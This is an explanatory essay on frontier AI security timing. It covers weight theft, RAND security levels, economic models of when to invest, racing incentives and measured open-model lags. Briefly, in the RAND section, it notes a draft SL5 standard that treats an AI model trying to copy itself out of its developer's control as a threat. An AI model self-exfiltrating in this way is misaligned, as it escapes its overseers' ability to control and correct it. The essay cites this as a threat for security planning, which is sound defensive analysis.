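# Does Delay Make Frontier AI Harder to Secure? The Case for Early Security Investment

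## The argument for securing AI models early

Frontier AI security is the protection of the most capable AI systems from theft, copying and sabotage. Only a few companies build these systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Several writers on AI policy hold that these companies should start on strong protection well before their models seem to need it. They argue that as AI systems grow more capable, a lead in AI becomes more valuable to thieves and more expensive to protect, so each year of delay does more harm than the last.

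The argument for securing AI models early contains two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that security is urgent, and the second is that each year of delay does more harm than the last. A leaking roof is urgent even if it lets in the same amount of water every night. Similarly, someone who thinks AI companies should already have fixed their security can still doubt that next year's delay will do more harm than this year's.

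### What there is to steal

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called model weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the file can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, explained why a thief would want to. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A thief avoids the training cost, pays only to run the model, and can use it without the developer's monitoring or usage limits. Security engineers call this kind of copying exfiltration.

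One property of weights, their size, helps the defender. GPT-4's weights file is probably terabytes in size. A developer can limit how fast data leaves the machines that store the file, and most employees who use the model never need to read it.

Algorithmic insights are much harder to contain. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) defines them as the techniques and know-how that materially improve AI systems. They are found in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and some can be explained in a short conversation. Experts at a RAND workshop thought that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which is central to the design of today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. The gains from such ideas add up. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance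 about every eight months.

Stolen weights are useful immediately, but they give the thief only one model, which will become outdated. A stolen technique is of little use to someone without computing power, data and good engineers, but a rival that has all of those can use it to improve every model it trains afterwards.

Data centres also need guarding, because they hold the model weights and because an attacker may prefer sabotage to theft. For *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report by Gladstone AI, a company that studies AI and national security, Harris and Harris (2025) toured a large AI data centre with former special forces operators. They found an attack that would cost $20,000 to $30,000 and disable a $2 billion facility for at least six months.

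Protecting a model's weights and the building that houses them does little to prevent distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the first model's outputs. The rival copies part of the first model's ability without obtaining the weights.

### Who the thieves are, and what a lead is

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind an operation, and defines a security level for each. A system at SL3, for instance, can probably hold off a professional criminal gang.

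| Level | What the system can probably withstand | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and disloyal insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
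| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

The insiders in the SL3 row may have far less money than a gang, but they already have access to the building. RAND cautiously describes SL5, the top of the scale, as a level at which one could "plausibly" claim to stop most such operations, and in 2024 it judged that nobody could yet reach that level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft of a standard for SL5, adds the threat of an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the developer's control.

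A lead is the time by which one developer or country is ahead of the next in AI capability. If a company is a year ahead and a rival copies its newest weights, the rival has caught up for that generation of model. It will fall behind again unless it also gets the insights needed to build the next one.

### What one more month of delay costs

A small sum helps to keep urgency apart from growing cost. Suppose a developer starts work on strong security in some month, and the protection takes effect T months later. T is the preparation time. Putting off the start by one more month then costs about

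*p × V + ΔR − D*

V is the damage a theft would do in the extra month without protection, and p is how much the protection would have lowered the chance of that theft. ΔR is how much more installation costs if it starts a month later. D is the saving from waiting, since strong security slows research and the developer avoids that slowdown for another month.

Security is urgent if the total is large now. The cost of delay grows only if the total is larger next month than this month, and larger again the month after. (The sum ignores interest on money spent early, which would favour waiting a little.)

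People who want early investment usually make four claims, often in one breath:

1. A lead gains value as AI grows more capable.
2. The system that needs a retrofit (security added to something already built and in use) gets bigger, and the habits of the people who run it harden.
3. Some measures have a preparation time that money cannot shorten much.
4. Nobody can recall a leak.

**Rising value.** Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the starkest version of the argument that model theft matters more as AI advances in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He conceded that the theft of GPT-4 would not matter much, but he worried about the theft of a model that could automate AI R&D, the research and engineering behind the next AI systems. A country that had been far behind could use many copies of the stolen model to do AI research and catch up with the leader. He thought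 a leader that was still one or two years ahead could spend months making very powerful systems safe, but one that was only a month or two ahead could not. Thiergart and colleagues likewise take a company close to fully automated AI R&D as their main case.

If that is right, V rises, and so does the loss from delay. The chance of an attack probably rises too. Aschenbrenner expected AI to become the top priority of every intelligence agency once governments grasped its importance, and he took some comfort in believing that China had not yet grasped it. Of the four claims, only rising value makes the loss from delay grow on its own. It is also a forecast, which holds only if capability keeps turning into advantage and the leader still has a lead worth stealing when that happens.

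Delay could make AI models harder to secure because designs become fixed and more machines hold the weights. Harris and Harris report that data centres probably cannot be upgraded to the strictest security standards after construction, because defences such as shielding against stray electromagnetic signals have to be part of the design. They also found in early 2025 that chip makers were already settling the designs of the accelerators that would fill data centres from 2026. Aschenbrenner expected the machines that run finished models for users to far outnumber those used for training, and a thief can take the same weights from either.

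All this raises the cost of retrofitting, but if that cost rises by the same amount every month, each month of delay is no more expensive than the last. The monthly increase would itself grow if companies kept doubling their fleets, since each month's delay would then add more unprotected hardware than the month before. This growth has a limit, because companies replace their chips every few years anyway, and one that can buy secure chips at the next purchase need not retrofit the old ones. Some fixes are also cheap to add late. One of the special forces operators thought that inexpensive add-ons would block the cheapest version of the attack on the data centre. An engineering culture that grew up on moving fast is surely hard to change, but it is unclear whether it is harder to change in its tenth year than in its fifth.

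**Preparation time.** Starting a month late delays protection by a month, whether the preparation time (T) is two months or two years, so a long T does not by itself make the effect of delay grow. It is a reason for urgency, because it brings forward the date by which work must start. Aschenbrenner thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the intellectual work people do, might arrive in three to four years and that security against states would take many years to build, so he wanted a crash programme immediately. A long T also makes the rising value of models matter more, because the extra month of exposure caused by a late start comes T months later, when there is more to steal and no amount of money can bring the protection forward.

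Some of the long waits that make up T come from physics and manufacturing, but others come from paperwork that a frightened government can waive. Thiergart and colleagues write that security features in chips take years to develop, and that a customer has to approach the chip maker while the architecture is still open. One expert told Harris and Harris that even SL4 would take at least a year and a half to two years, with massive investment. But the same report notes that a large gas-fired power plant takes five to seven years to set up, and the specialists Harris and Harris interviewed thought it could take just over two if permits and supply problems went away.

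**Leaks are permanent.** RAND counts at least one leading model, and arguably two, that leaked irreversibly. Since the developer cannot get the file back, its loss from a theft includes every later use of the stolen model. This makes V large, which is a good reason to hurry, but it does not make V rise over time. It even lowers V slightly over time, because once the most feared rival has a given model or technique, further guarding keeps it only from everybody else. A permanent leak also matters only while what leaked is still worth having, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that some insights give an edge for weeks and others for years.

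### Who made the case

The call for better security at AI developers is older than the argument about growing cost. In 2019, Claire Zabel and Luke Muehlhauser wrote about information security careers as a way to reduce catastrophic risks. In 2022, Ladish and Heim argued for making the subject a priority in *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*. In 2024, RAND argued that if AI systems were to become much more capable within a few years, adequate security would require investment to start immediately.

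Aschenbrenner used this to argue against waiting. He expected the American government to demand a security crackdown eventually, even if only on the brink of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at practically everything). A developer that had done little by then would have to introduce extreme measures "from a standing start", which he thought would slow research much more than raising security step by step. It would also have to choose between continuing without adequate security, which would in effect hand its model to China, and waiting for the security work to finish, which might lose it its lead.

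Aschenbrenner offered no measurements to compare gradual with sudden security, and either could delay a developer more. Suppose careful security slows a developer's research by 10 per cent, a figure he used for illustration. Over three years, the developer loses 3.6 months of progress. A second developer that ignores security for those three years and then has to stop for six months loses more, but if it stops for only three months, it loses less. His conclusion can still hold in that case if a month lost on the edge of automated AI R&D matters more than a month lost earlier. The "standing start" argument therefore needs either a long stop, which means a long preparation time, or a steep rise in the value of a month. It is a fairly good argument that security becomes more burdensome with delay, but it depends on two of the other claims.

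He made a different argument about algorithmic insights. He thought the theft of weights would matter in a few years, but the theft of insights mattered already, because companies were then working out the techniques that would lead to AGI. He predicted that they would leak the key ones to China within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026. This argument is only about urgency. If anything, it implies that part of the harm from delay comes early and levels off once the important secrets are out.

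He did think companies could keep such secrets, because perhaps a few dozen people at a company need to know how a given breakthrough works in detail, and a company can vet and monitor that many. His example was quantitative trading firms, which keep their edge even though an hour's conversation would be enough to give away what makes them profitable.

Aschenbrenner also answered people who thought strict security would slow American companies too much. He wrote that it is better for an American lead to grow at 90 per cent of full speed than for China to steal everything and leave no lead. That is clearly true, but the comparison assumes that thieves take everything without strict security and nothing with it, which is never the case in a real choice between two levels of protection.

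In *Why Security Comes First*, written shortly before Donald Trump's second term, Miles Brundage, a policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, ranked security as more urgent than even safety research. He argued that developers can hand some safety research to AI later, since a reasonably safe model can help make its successor safer, for instance by improving its training. Secure chips, new data centres and security clearances can't be sped up in the same way, because much of security is physical while safety is mostly a matter of software. He expected them to take longer than the gap between model generations. He also thought that a technology has to stay in one place before anybody can govern it.

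This shows that a company with limited attention should begin with the slow items, which is useful advice even if each month of delay does the same harm. It doesn't show that the harm grows. Brundage hoped that the experts who said the work would take years would turn out as wrong as those who in 2020 expected a Covid vaccine to take many years, but he admitted that he had no very solid basis for this hope. He also acknowledged that a company that tightens security alone may lose ground to its competitors, so he wanted companies to act together.

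Harris and Harris make the engineering case for early investment, warning that "security can't be bolted on later". After a year of interviews with more than 100 specialists, they argue that few people yet account for the military value of very advanced AI, so paying for the protection it would need is hard to justify. By the time that value is obvious, they warn, the chips and buildings will already exist in an insecure form. They propose betting on secure infrastructure now, starting with small prototypes. A developer could set up a single AI chip, or a group of eight, have skilled attackers test it, fix what they break, and only then build the large version.

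Their evidence deserves some caution, because most of the interviewees are anonymous and long passages are blacked out, so outsiders cannot check the most alarming parts. They also state that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company, and that there is therefore no lead to lose until the companies fix their security. This is a strong reason to act, but it fits poorly with the idea that the worst harm from delay still lies ahead, unless future models are worth far more than the ones China has supposedly taken. The argument therefore depends again on models becoming more valuable.

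Thiergart and colleagues have since made a milder version of the argument. They warn that the slowest measures "cannot be retrofitted on short notice", so they want companies to do the slow work early enough that they can reach SL5 within six months of deciding that they need to, without working under the strictest security from today. In terms of the sum above, a company would pay for the buildings and chips now and put off D, the drag on research, until V is high enough to justify it. This seems to be the best form of the argument, because companies would spend early only on measures that take a long time to prepare.

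### The main replies

In Redwood Research's *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier* (June 2024), Buck Shlegeris replied to RAND and Aschenbrenner that developers will, by assumption, have powerful AI during the period these writers worry about, and that it might make security "wildly easier". A developer that waits could then pay less for the same protection. Others think leads are too short to be worth protecting at great expense. Schneier makes a related point about misuse in *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That*, where he expects restrictions at the large companies to delay misuse by "a few months at best" because the open models that people run for themselves will not have them. Strict security may also slow a developer enough to erase the lead it is meant to protect, since RAND itself expects SL4 to require significantly more compromises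 on productivity than lower levels.

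## Economic models of when to invest in security

Economists studied how much companies should spend on security, and when, long before the theft of AI model weights became a concern. Most of their models describe a victim who can recover from a loss and do better next time. Such models fit a bank that loses money to card fraud better than an AI company whose best model has been stolen, so each economic model needs to be checked against the case of a single, irreversible theft.

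### How much is worth spending

Most later work starts from a model by two accounting professors at the University of Maryland. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a firm should spend to protect a set of information, such as a customer list or a strategic plan. An attack comes with probability t, and without extra protection it succeeds with probability v, the information's vulnerability. A successful attack costs the firm λ. They write L for t × λ, so a firm that spends nothing expects to lose vL. If it spends z, the chance that an attack succeeds falls from v to S(z, v), and the expected net benefit of the spending is

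*ENBIS(z) = [v − S(z, v)] × L − z*

In Gordon and Loeb's model, a firm should keep spending on security until the last dollar prevents one dollar of expected loss. The model assumes that each extra dollar prevents some loss, but less than the one before, and that no finite sum makes the information perfectly safe.

Calculating a budget requires a specific formula for S. One family Gordon and Loeb used is v/(αz + 1)^β, where α and β measure how productive the spending is. If β = 1, α = 0.00001, the potential loss L is $400,000 and the information is so exposed that every attack succeeds, the best budget is $100,000, a quarter of the expected loss. Quadrupling the potential loss to $1.6 million only triples the best budget, to $300,000. For this family and one other, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best budget never exceeds 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of the expected loss.

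In the other family, v^(αz+1), very exposed information can cost so much to protect that the firm does best to spend nothing on it. With the same α and L as before, spending is worthwhile only when v is between roughly 0.1 and 0.7. Gordon and Loeb give the example of news that a company wants to sell a division, which can leak through so many people that watching them all achieves little. Algorithmic insights might be similar if an overheard phone call is enough to give one away, but not if Aschenbrenner is right that only a few dozen people need to know the details of a breakthrough.

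The 37 per cent rule does not hold for every S that meets Gordon and Loeb's assumptions, though people often quote it as a law. Gordon and Loeb left the question open. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, constructed cases within those assumptions in which the best budget comes close to 50 per cent of the expected loss, and close to 100 per cent once he dropped a smoothness condition. He credits Hausken with the first counterexamples, which departed further from the original model. *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) describes a 2012 proof by Baryshnikov as establishing the rule in full generality, but the counterexamples show that the rule needs a further condition. *SECAdvisor* (2023), a paper on a planning tool, gives one: S must be log-convex, which means that each extra dollar removes a smaller percentage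 of the remaining risk than the last. In Willemson's cases the percentage rises instead, because the final dollars eliminate all the risk that remains.

Security against states probably looks more like Willemson's cases, because a half-finished shielded data centre keeps out hardly any attackers that the old building didn't. Gordon and Loeb also assume no fixed costs, and they note that a large enough fixed cost would make it best to spend nothing. Their rule is therefore a poor guide to the budget for SL5 and could set it too high or too low.

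The Gordon-Loeb model can account for a theft that nobody can reverse, because λ can include all the profits that the firm will lose afterwards. It works poorly for very large losses, because it assumes a firm that considers only average outcomes. Gordon and Loeb say that the model is not meant for national assets or for losses that could be catastrophic. The bigger problem for the argument about delay is that the model has a single period, in which every decision and every outcome happens at once. It implies that a more valuable AI model deserves a bigger security budget, but a developer can't use it to decide whether to spend the money this year or next.

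Later researchers have added time to the Gordon-Loeb model in several ways. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) replaces the fixed threat with attacks that come in bursts. *Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies* (2021) extends the model to include the arrival of a radically better security technology, which the original does not allow for. This is close to Shlegeris's reason for waiting, since he expects powerful AI to be such a technology.

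### Waiting as an option

A company that can invest now or later holds something like a financial option, which economists call a real option. Investing now uses up that option. Gordon, Loeb and William Lucyshyn applied this idea to security in *Information Security Expenditures and Real Options* (2003). They described a "wait-and-see" approach, in which a company that doesn't yet know how serious a threat its attackers pose may do better to find out before it spends.

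Suppose, for example, that a security programme costs $10 million and stops all later losses. The company is equally likely to face serious attackers, who would take $18 million over the coming years, or mild ones, who would take $4 million. Buying the programme at once saves $11 million on average, for a net gain of $1 million. If the company instead waits a year, it learns which kind of attackers it faces, but serious attackers would take $3 million of the $18 million in that time. If the attackers are serious, the programme still saves $15 million, for a net gain of $5 million. If they are mild, the company buys nothing. Waiting therefore gains $2.5 million on average, compared with $1 million for buying at once.

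In this example, waiting is the better choice as long as serious attackers take less than a third of the $18 million in the first year. If a single theft that year costs $12 million, only $6 million is left to save. The programme is then no longer worth its price, and the company has gained nothing by waiting.

Wait-and-see therefore makes sense only if early losses are small compared with later ones, the company learns something by waiting, and the money can't be recovered once spent. The last condition holds for an isolated data centre but mostly not for a team of guards, so there is little option value in delaying the guards.

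A developer that waits for its own weights to be stolen learns from the theft only after suffering the loss. It can learn earlier by testing how capable its next model is before anyone steals it, and by watching what happens to its competitors. *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* summarises later work by Gordon and other colleagues, which found that sharing information about attacks reduces uncertainty, lowering the value of deferring investment and bringing it forward. If AI companies told one another about attempted thefts, each would have less reason to delay investing in security.

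Ordinary companies do seem to wait. Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector*, studied four firms that had suffered large breaches: the retailers Target and Neiman Marcus, the security company RSA and the bank JPMorgan Chase. They found that firms raise security spending immediately and significantly after a big breach, which they consider consistent with a wait-and-see approach. This pattern is also consistent with neglect, and we can't tell from four cases which explains it.

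They also found that even major breaches usually had no significant long-term effect on a firm's finances, such as its share price. Waiting makes sense when breaches do so little lasting damage, but a developer whose most important model has been copied may suffer lasting financial harm. The executives Gordon and colleagues interviewed also gave little or no thought to the harm a breach does to outsiders. If much of the harm from a stolen AI model falls on people other than its developer, a developer that times its security spending to best serve its shareholders will still start later than is best for everyone else.

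### Fixing the weakest link after an attack

Another good reason to wait is that a defender may not know where to spend. In Böhme and Moore's (2010) Iterated Weakest Link model, a defender faces 25 possible attacks, each with a matching defence. In every round the attacker uses the cheapest attack that still works, if it is profitable, and the defender can then block that attack before the next round. The attacker knows what each attack costs to carry out, but the defender has only a rough idea, and σ measures the defender's uncertainty.

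One model compares a defender who must buy all its defences at the start with one who can add more later. The protected asset is worth $1 million, and each successful attack costs the defender $25,000.

| Uncertainty (σ) | Defences bought, no later chance | Rounds with an attack | Defences bought at first, more allowed later | Rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
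| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

With moderate uncertainty (σ = 1), a defender who can add defences later buys fewer at first and suffers more attacks, but wastes less. Its return on security spending is 53 per cent, against 31 per cent for a defender who can invest only once. Böhme and Moore conclude from this that some breaches are a side effect of a sensible strategy. But in the lower rows of the table, where uncertainty is much higher, the defender with only one chance protects nothing, while the one who can add defences later still buys seven or three at the outset, depending on the row. Being able to add defences later can therefore increase early investment.

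British banks had a similar experience when they replaced signatures with PINs. Fraud in shops fell, as they had expected, but they had not foreseen how quickly criminals would move to overseas cash machines and to purchases made without the physical card. The banks then worked on those kinds of fraud. They could afford to respond after the fact because no single fraud cost them very much.

In the table's example, an attack costs 2.5 per cent of the asset's value. If each attack took the whole $1 million instead, attacks in 6.1 per cent of rounds would cost an average of $61,000 a round, more than the asset's 5 per cent return. The defender would have to change its strategy and buy much more defence at the start. The model also assumes that a new defence works by the next round. A hole that takes three years to close stays open for many rounds, so identifying it does not help much.

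Böhme and Moore themselves give a reason to start early. Some defences need a large outlay that the defender can't recover. When they added these sunk costs to their model, a moderately uncertain defender bought more protection in advance. Chips and buildings surely involve such costs.

Their point about not knowing where to spend does apply to AI companies, but a company can find its weak points before a thief exploits them. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends the model to security work done before a system goes into use, which reduces the defender's uncertainty and raises the attacker's costs. Harris and Harris's proposal to have skilled attackers target a small prototype would serve the same purpose, giving the company the information a breach would have provided while breaking only a few machines.

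### A worked example

None of these models contains both a preparation time and a prize that grows, so an illustration with made-up figures may help. A security programme costs K today, and its price falls at rate c a year as the technology improves. Until the programme is finished, the yearly chance of a theft is h; afterwards it is zero. A theft would cost V today, and that loss grows at rate g. The preparation time is T. If the company starts s years from now, its total expected cost is the price of the programme plus the losses it expects before the programme is finished:

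*Ke^(−cs) + ∫ hVe^(gu) du*, taken from u = 0 to u = s + T

Waiting slightly longer makes the first term smaller and the second one bigger. Waiting therefore pays only while

*cKe^(−cs) > hVe^(g(s+T))*

The left side is what the company saves by waiting, and the right side is what it risks. The right side uses the risk at the time the programme finishes, because that is when a late start leaves the extra gap.

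Suppose K is $1 billion, c is 0.3 (so the price drops by about 26 per cent in the first year), h is 5 per cent, and V is $2 billion and doubles every year. The table shows both sides as they stand today, in billions of dollars a year, for long and short preparation times. It also shows them for a V that falls by three-quarters every year, and for a programme whose price rises at 0.1 a year.

| What happens to V and the price | Preparation time | Saved by waiting | Risked by waiting | Best start |
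|---|---|---|---|---|
| V doubles, price falls | 3 years | 0.3 | 0.8 | Now |
| V doubles, price falls | 6 months | 0.3 | 0.14 | In about nine months |
| V falls fourfold, price falls | 3 years | 0.3 | 0.002 | Never |
| V falls fourfold, price falls | 6 months | 0.3 | 0.05 | Never |
| V doubles, price rises | 3 years | −0.1 | 0.8 | Now |
| V doubles, price rises | 6 months | −0.1 | 0.14 | Now |

The first two rows differ only in preparation time, but they have opposite answers. The threshold is about 19 months. If the programme takes longer than that, the company should start at once. If it takes three years, the best start date was about a year ago.

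Longer preparation favours an earlier start only because V is growing. If V stayed at $2 billion, the company should wait about three years and eight months whether the programme takes six months or ten years. Someone who argues for an early start purely from long preparation times is therefore assuming, perhaps without noticing, that V will grow.

The same figures show the difference between urgency and growing cost. In the first row, delay costs the company $0.5 billion a year at today's rate (0.8 less 0.3). The rate rises to about $1.4 billion a year from now, and to $3 billion a year after that. People who warn about growing cost have this pattern in mind. Suppose instead that V is constant at $10 billion and the price of the programme never changes. Delay again costs $0.5 billion a year, so the company should still hurry, but the cost is the same next year as this year.

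V would fall fourfold a year for a company whose rivals were about to build equally good models on their own. Even if the company never built any protection, its total expected future losses would be about $72 million, so it would not be worth spending $1 billion to avoid them.

When the price rises, waiting saves nothing, so the company should start now or not at all. If V is also falling fourfold a year, the programme gets more expensive every month and is still not worth buying. The inequality gives the best start date only if the programme is worth buying, and someone has to check that separately.

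The example leaves out a good deal. The most important omission is the drag that strong security puts on research. In the first row, a drag worth more than $0.5 billion a year would make it better to wait, but not for long: at $0.6 billion, the growth of V overtakes it in about two months. (Interest on the money favours waiting as well. At 10 per cent a year it doesn't change the first row's answer.)

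The example also holds h, the chance of theft, fixed, but a rising h has the same effect as a faster-growing V. On the other hand, the example counts the full loss from theft every year, even though a first theft of the weights would remove part of the later risk. This error is not huge, because new models keep arriving. Even if one theft removed all later risk, there would be an 86 per cent chance that no theft had happened after three years, and the answer in the first row would not change.

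Real security programmes also have several parts, which can start at different times. Suppose that protection requires a building that takes three years and strict working rules that take six months. The company should start on the building now and wait two and a half years before starting on the rules, since the rules slow everyone down and do nothing until the building is finished. This is the readiness plan of Thiergart and colleagues, and it follows directly from the arithmetic.

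Finally, the example treats g, c and T as known, but nobody knows them with much confidence. A company that expected to learn V's growth rate within a few months would have some reason to wait until then before investing, as in the options model.

### When the attacker responds

The example assumes a 5 per cent chance of theft each year whatever the company does, but real thieves take a company's defences into account. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (Ebel and Mitra, 2022) models an attacker with goals and a budget. It finds that a defender who cares only about average outcomes may rationally spend as much as the entire potential loss, and that a small change in vulnerability can switch the best policy from "all in" to spending nothing. The Gordon–Loeb budget was too small over broad ranges of parameter values. *Rational Theory of Information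 Security Battle* (Goto and Tatsumi, 2016) adds a calculating attacker to a model of timing, in which each side may want to move before the other.

The most recent work of this kind, *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026), considers a developer defending an AI system that is already in use. The model is a Stackelberg game, meaning that one player, here the developer, commits first and the other sees the commitment before choosing. The developer decides how much to spend on discovery, which is testing that finds a security hole before the attacker does, and on repair, which is ending a break-in after it has begun. The attacker then decides how hard to search for holes, if at all.

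If the attacker finds holes at rate x and the defender at rate m, the attacker gets there first with probability x/(x + m). A successful break-in then lasts 1/μ on average, where μ is the rate of repair. The attacker gives up altogether once

*m × μ ≥ θ*

where θ is the attacker's gain per unit of time inside the system, multiplied by how productive its searching is and divided by the cost of searching. Since only the product matters, a defender can scare off an attacker by finding holes quickly, by closing them quickly, or by some of each.

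But scaring it off may cost more than the break-ins would. Majumdar and Chavan find five regimes, depending on the prices of discovery and repair:

- The defender buys nothing beyond what it already has.
- It buys only discovery, and attacks continue.
- It buys only repair, and attacks continue.
- It buys both, and attacks continue.
- It buys just enough to make the attacker give up.

Write κ for the price of a unit of discovery, η for the price of a unit of repair, L for the defender's loss per unit of time during a break-in, and m₀ for the discovery rate it starts with. If the existing defences don't already deter the attacker, buying deterrence is the best choice exactly when

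*κ ≤ L/(2θ)* or *η ≤ Lm₀²/(2θ²)*

With the paper's simulation values, that means a κ of at most 1 or an η of at most 0.25. At κ = 1.5 and η = 2, the defender buys both discovery and repair, and the attacker still gets in a third of the time. In one experiment where attacks cost very little to mount, the best defender spends only on repair. This defender averages 0.30 units of time under compromise and has total costs of 4.10, compared with 0.79 and 6.57 for a defender who can buy only discovery. Majumdar and Chavan chose these values for illustration and did not fit them to any record of real attacks.

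Their formulas pose a problem for the argument from rising value. Suppose an AI system becomes twice as valuable, so that the attacker's gain and the defender's loss both double. Then L and θ both double, which leaves the first threshold unchanged and halves the second. Deterrence now takes more discovery and repair but is no more worthwhile. It becomes more worthwhile only if the defender's loss grows faster than the attacker's gain. That could be true of a model whose theft endangers the public, but it needs a separate argument.

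The model fits stolen weights badly because its losses stop when the defender repairs the hole, and a repair does not bring the weights back. One could instead read μ as the rate at which a stolen model goes out of date, which the defender can't raise by investing. Repair is then no longer one of the defender's choices, and the discovery needed for deterrence is θ/μ, so a stolen file that stays useful for twice as long requires twice as much discovery. Fast response still helps somewhat against theft, since a defender that notices the copying halfway through can stop it.

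An earlier part of the same paper also bears on irreversible theft. If a system has a fixed number of possible attacks, testing keeps a steady chance of finding each one, and repairs work and last, the defender will eventually close every hole. If the list of possible attacks keeps growing, each attack is still eventually repaired, but some hole may be open at any given moment. A defender who can recover from a break-in can tolerate that, but a thief needs to exploit only one open hole once to steal model weights irreversibly.

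The model covers how much security to buy and what kind, but not when to start, because the defender commits once, at the beginning. It does give a reason to doubt the worked example's assumption that h is fixed, because good enough protection can reduce the chance of an attack to zero, while half-measures may leave the attacker searching as before.

### Does better security encourage a race?

One objection to strong security is that it gives states and companies more reason to race to very powerful AI. If a rival can easily steal the winner's model, winning brings only a short advantage, and losing is less bad because the loser soon has a copy. Strong security makes theft harder, so winning is worth more and losing is worse.

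Some made-up numbers illustrate the size of the effect. Suppose sole possession of a powerful system is worth 100 to a state, and the loser gets nothing. If the loser steals a copy, the two states are level and it no longer matters who won. With a 90 per cent chance of theft, winning is worth 10 more than losing on average. If security cuts that chance to 10 per cent, winning is worth 90 more, so the incentive to race is nine times as large.

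The counterargument is that easy theft also forces a race. Aschenbrenner argues that a leader only a month or two ahead cannot pause to make its system safe. A leader whose weights leak never has more time than that. With the same chances of theft and a 12-month lead, the leader keeps an average lead of 1.2 months under poor security and 10.8 months under good security, which is also a ninefold increase. In this simple model, better security increases the temptation to race and the time available for caution by the same factor.

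Whether security helps depends on how the leader uses the extra months it gains and how rivals respond. Security is good if the leader spends those months on safety work, but not if it spends them getting further ahead. In either case, a frightened rival may put more money into its own programme or attack the leader's data centres. Aschenbrenner assumes that the leader would spend the time on safety. He may be right, but no economic model can establish that.

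A related worry is that strong security could upset the balance between states. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a world in which countries hold back because each could sabotage the other's AI projects. That arrangement largely requires security strong enough to keep models from terrorists and criminals but weak enough for states to see into each other's projects and disrupt them. Security at SL5 would presumably end it. Barnett and Scher, whose institute favours an international halt to dangerous AI development, aren't sure that such a standoff would be stable anyway, and they rate its risk of war as high.

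The racing objection is a weak reason to delay, though. A state deciding how hard to race cares whether the winner will be able to protect its model from theft when the race ends, and current security is a poor guide to that. If everyone expects strong security by then, the temptation to race already exists, and a developer that starts its security work late reduces it only if the work isn't finished in time. The objection is therefore an argument for leaving powerful models permanently open to theft by other states, which few people who raise it seem to want.

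## Measurements of what a lead is worth and how long it lasts

In the worked example, the best time to start depended heavily on whether models were gaining or losing value. Researchers have measured how many months the followers are behind, and there is some evidence on what a month is worth, but nobody can measure the value of a lead directly.

### How far behind the followers are

Most of the measurements compare closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. An open-weight model will probably match today's best closed model eventually, so the lag between the two limits how much time someone saves by stealing the closed one. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the lag is also a rough guide to the gap between the United States and China.

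The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many standard tests into a single score for each model. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better than that day's best open model. Open models lagged by four months on average. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

"Not clearly better" is a standard generous to open models. Epoch resampled its test results many times and counted an open model as level if it won in at least 5 per cent of the samples. If the open model has to score higher outright, the lag is six months. The average gap in points was about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart. The lag is therefore four, six or eight months, depending on how sure one wants to be that the open model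 has caught up.

To compare AI models, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) assumes that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the test results. In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had evaluated, and found it about level with GPT-5, which was then eight months old. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro looked level with American models that were only two months old.

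CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results and included some that are not public, so its figure deserves more trust than DeepSeek's. But Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, objects that a few unusual tests greatly affect CAISI's overall score. It also points out that both CAISI and Epoch run models without the coding tools that developers train them to use.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). The Chinese open model GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated company network, where an attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it comes from only a few networks. Epoch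 AI's *Open-weight models* page lists a newer estimate for hacking, from October 2026.

| Who measured | What | Period or model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 |
| Epoch AI | General ability | January to May 2026 | 4 (6 on the stricter test) |
| CAISI | General ability | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 |
| AISI | Hacking | Open models of January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 |
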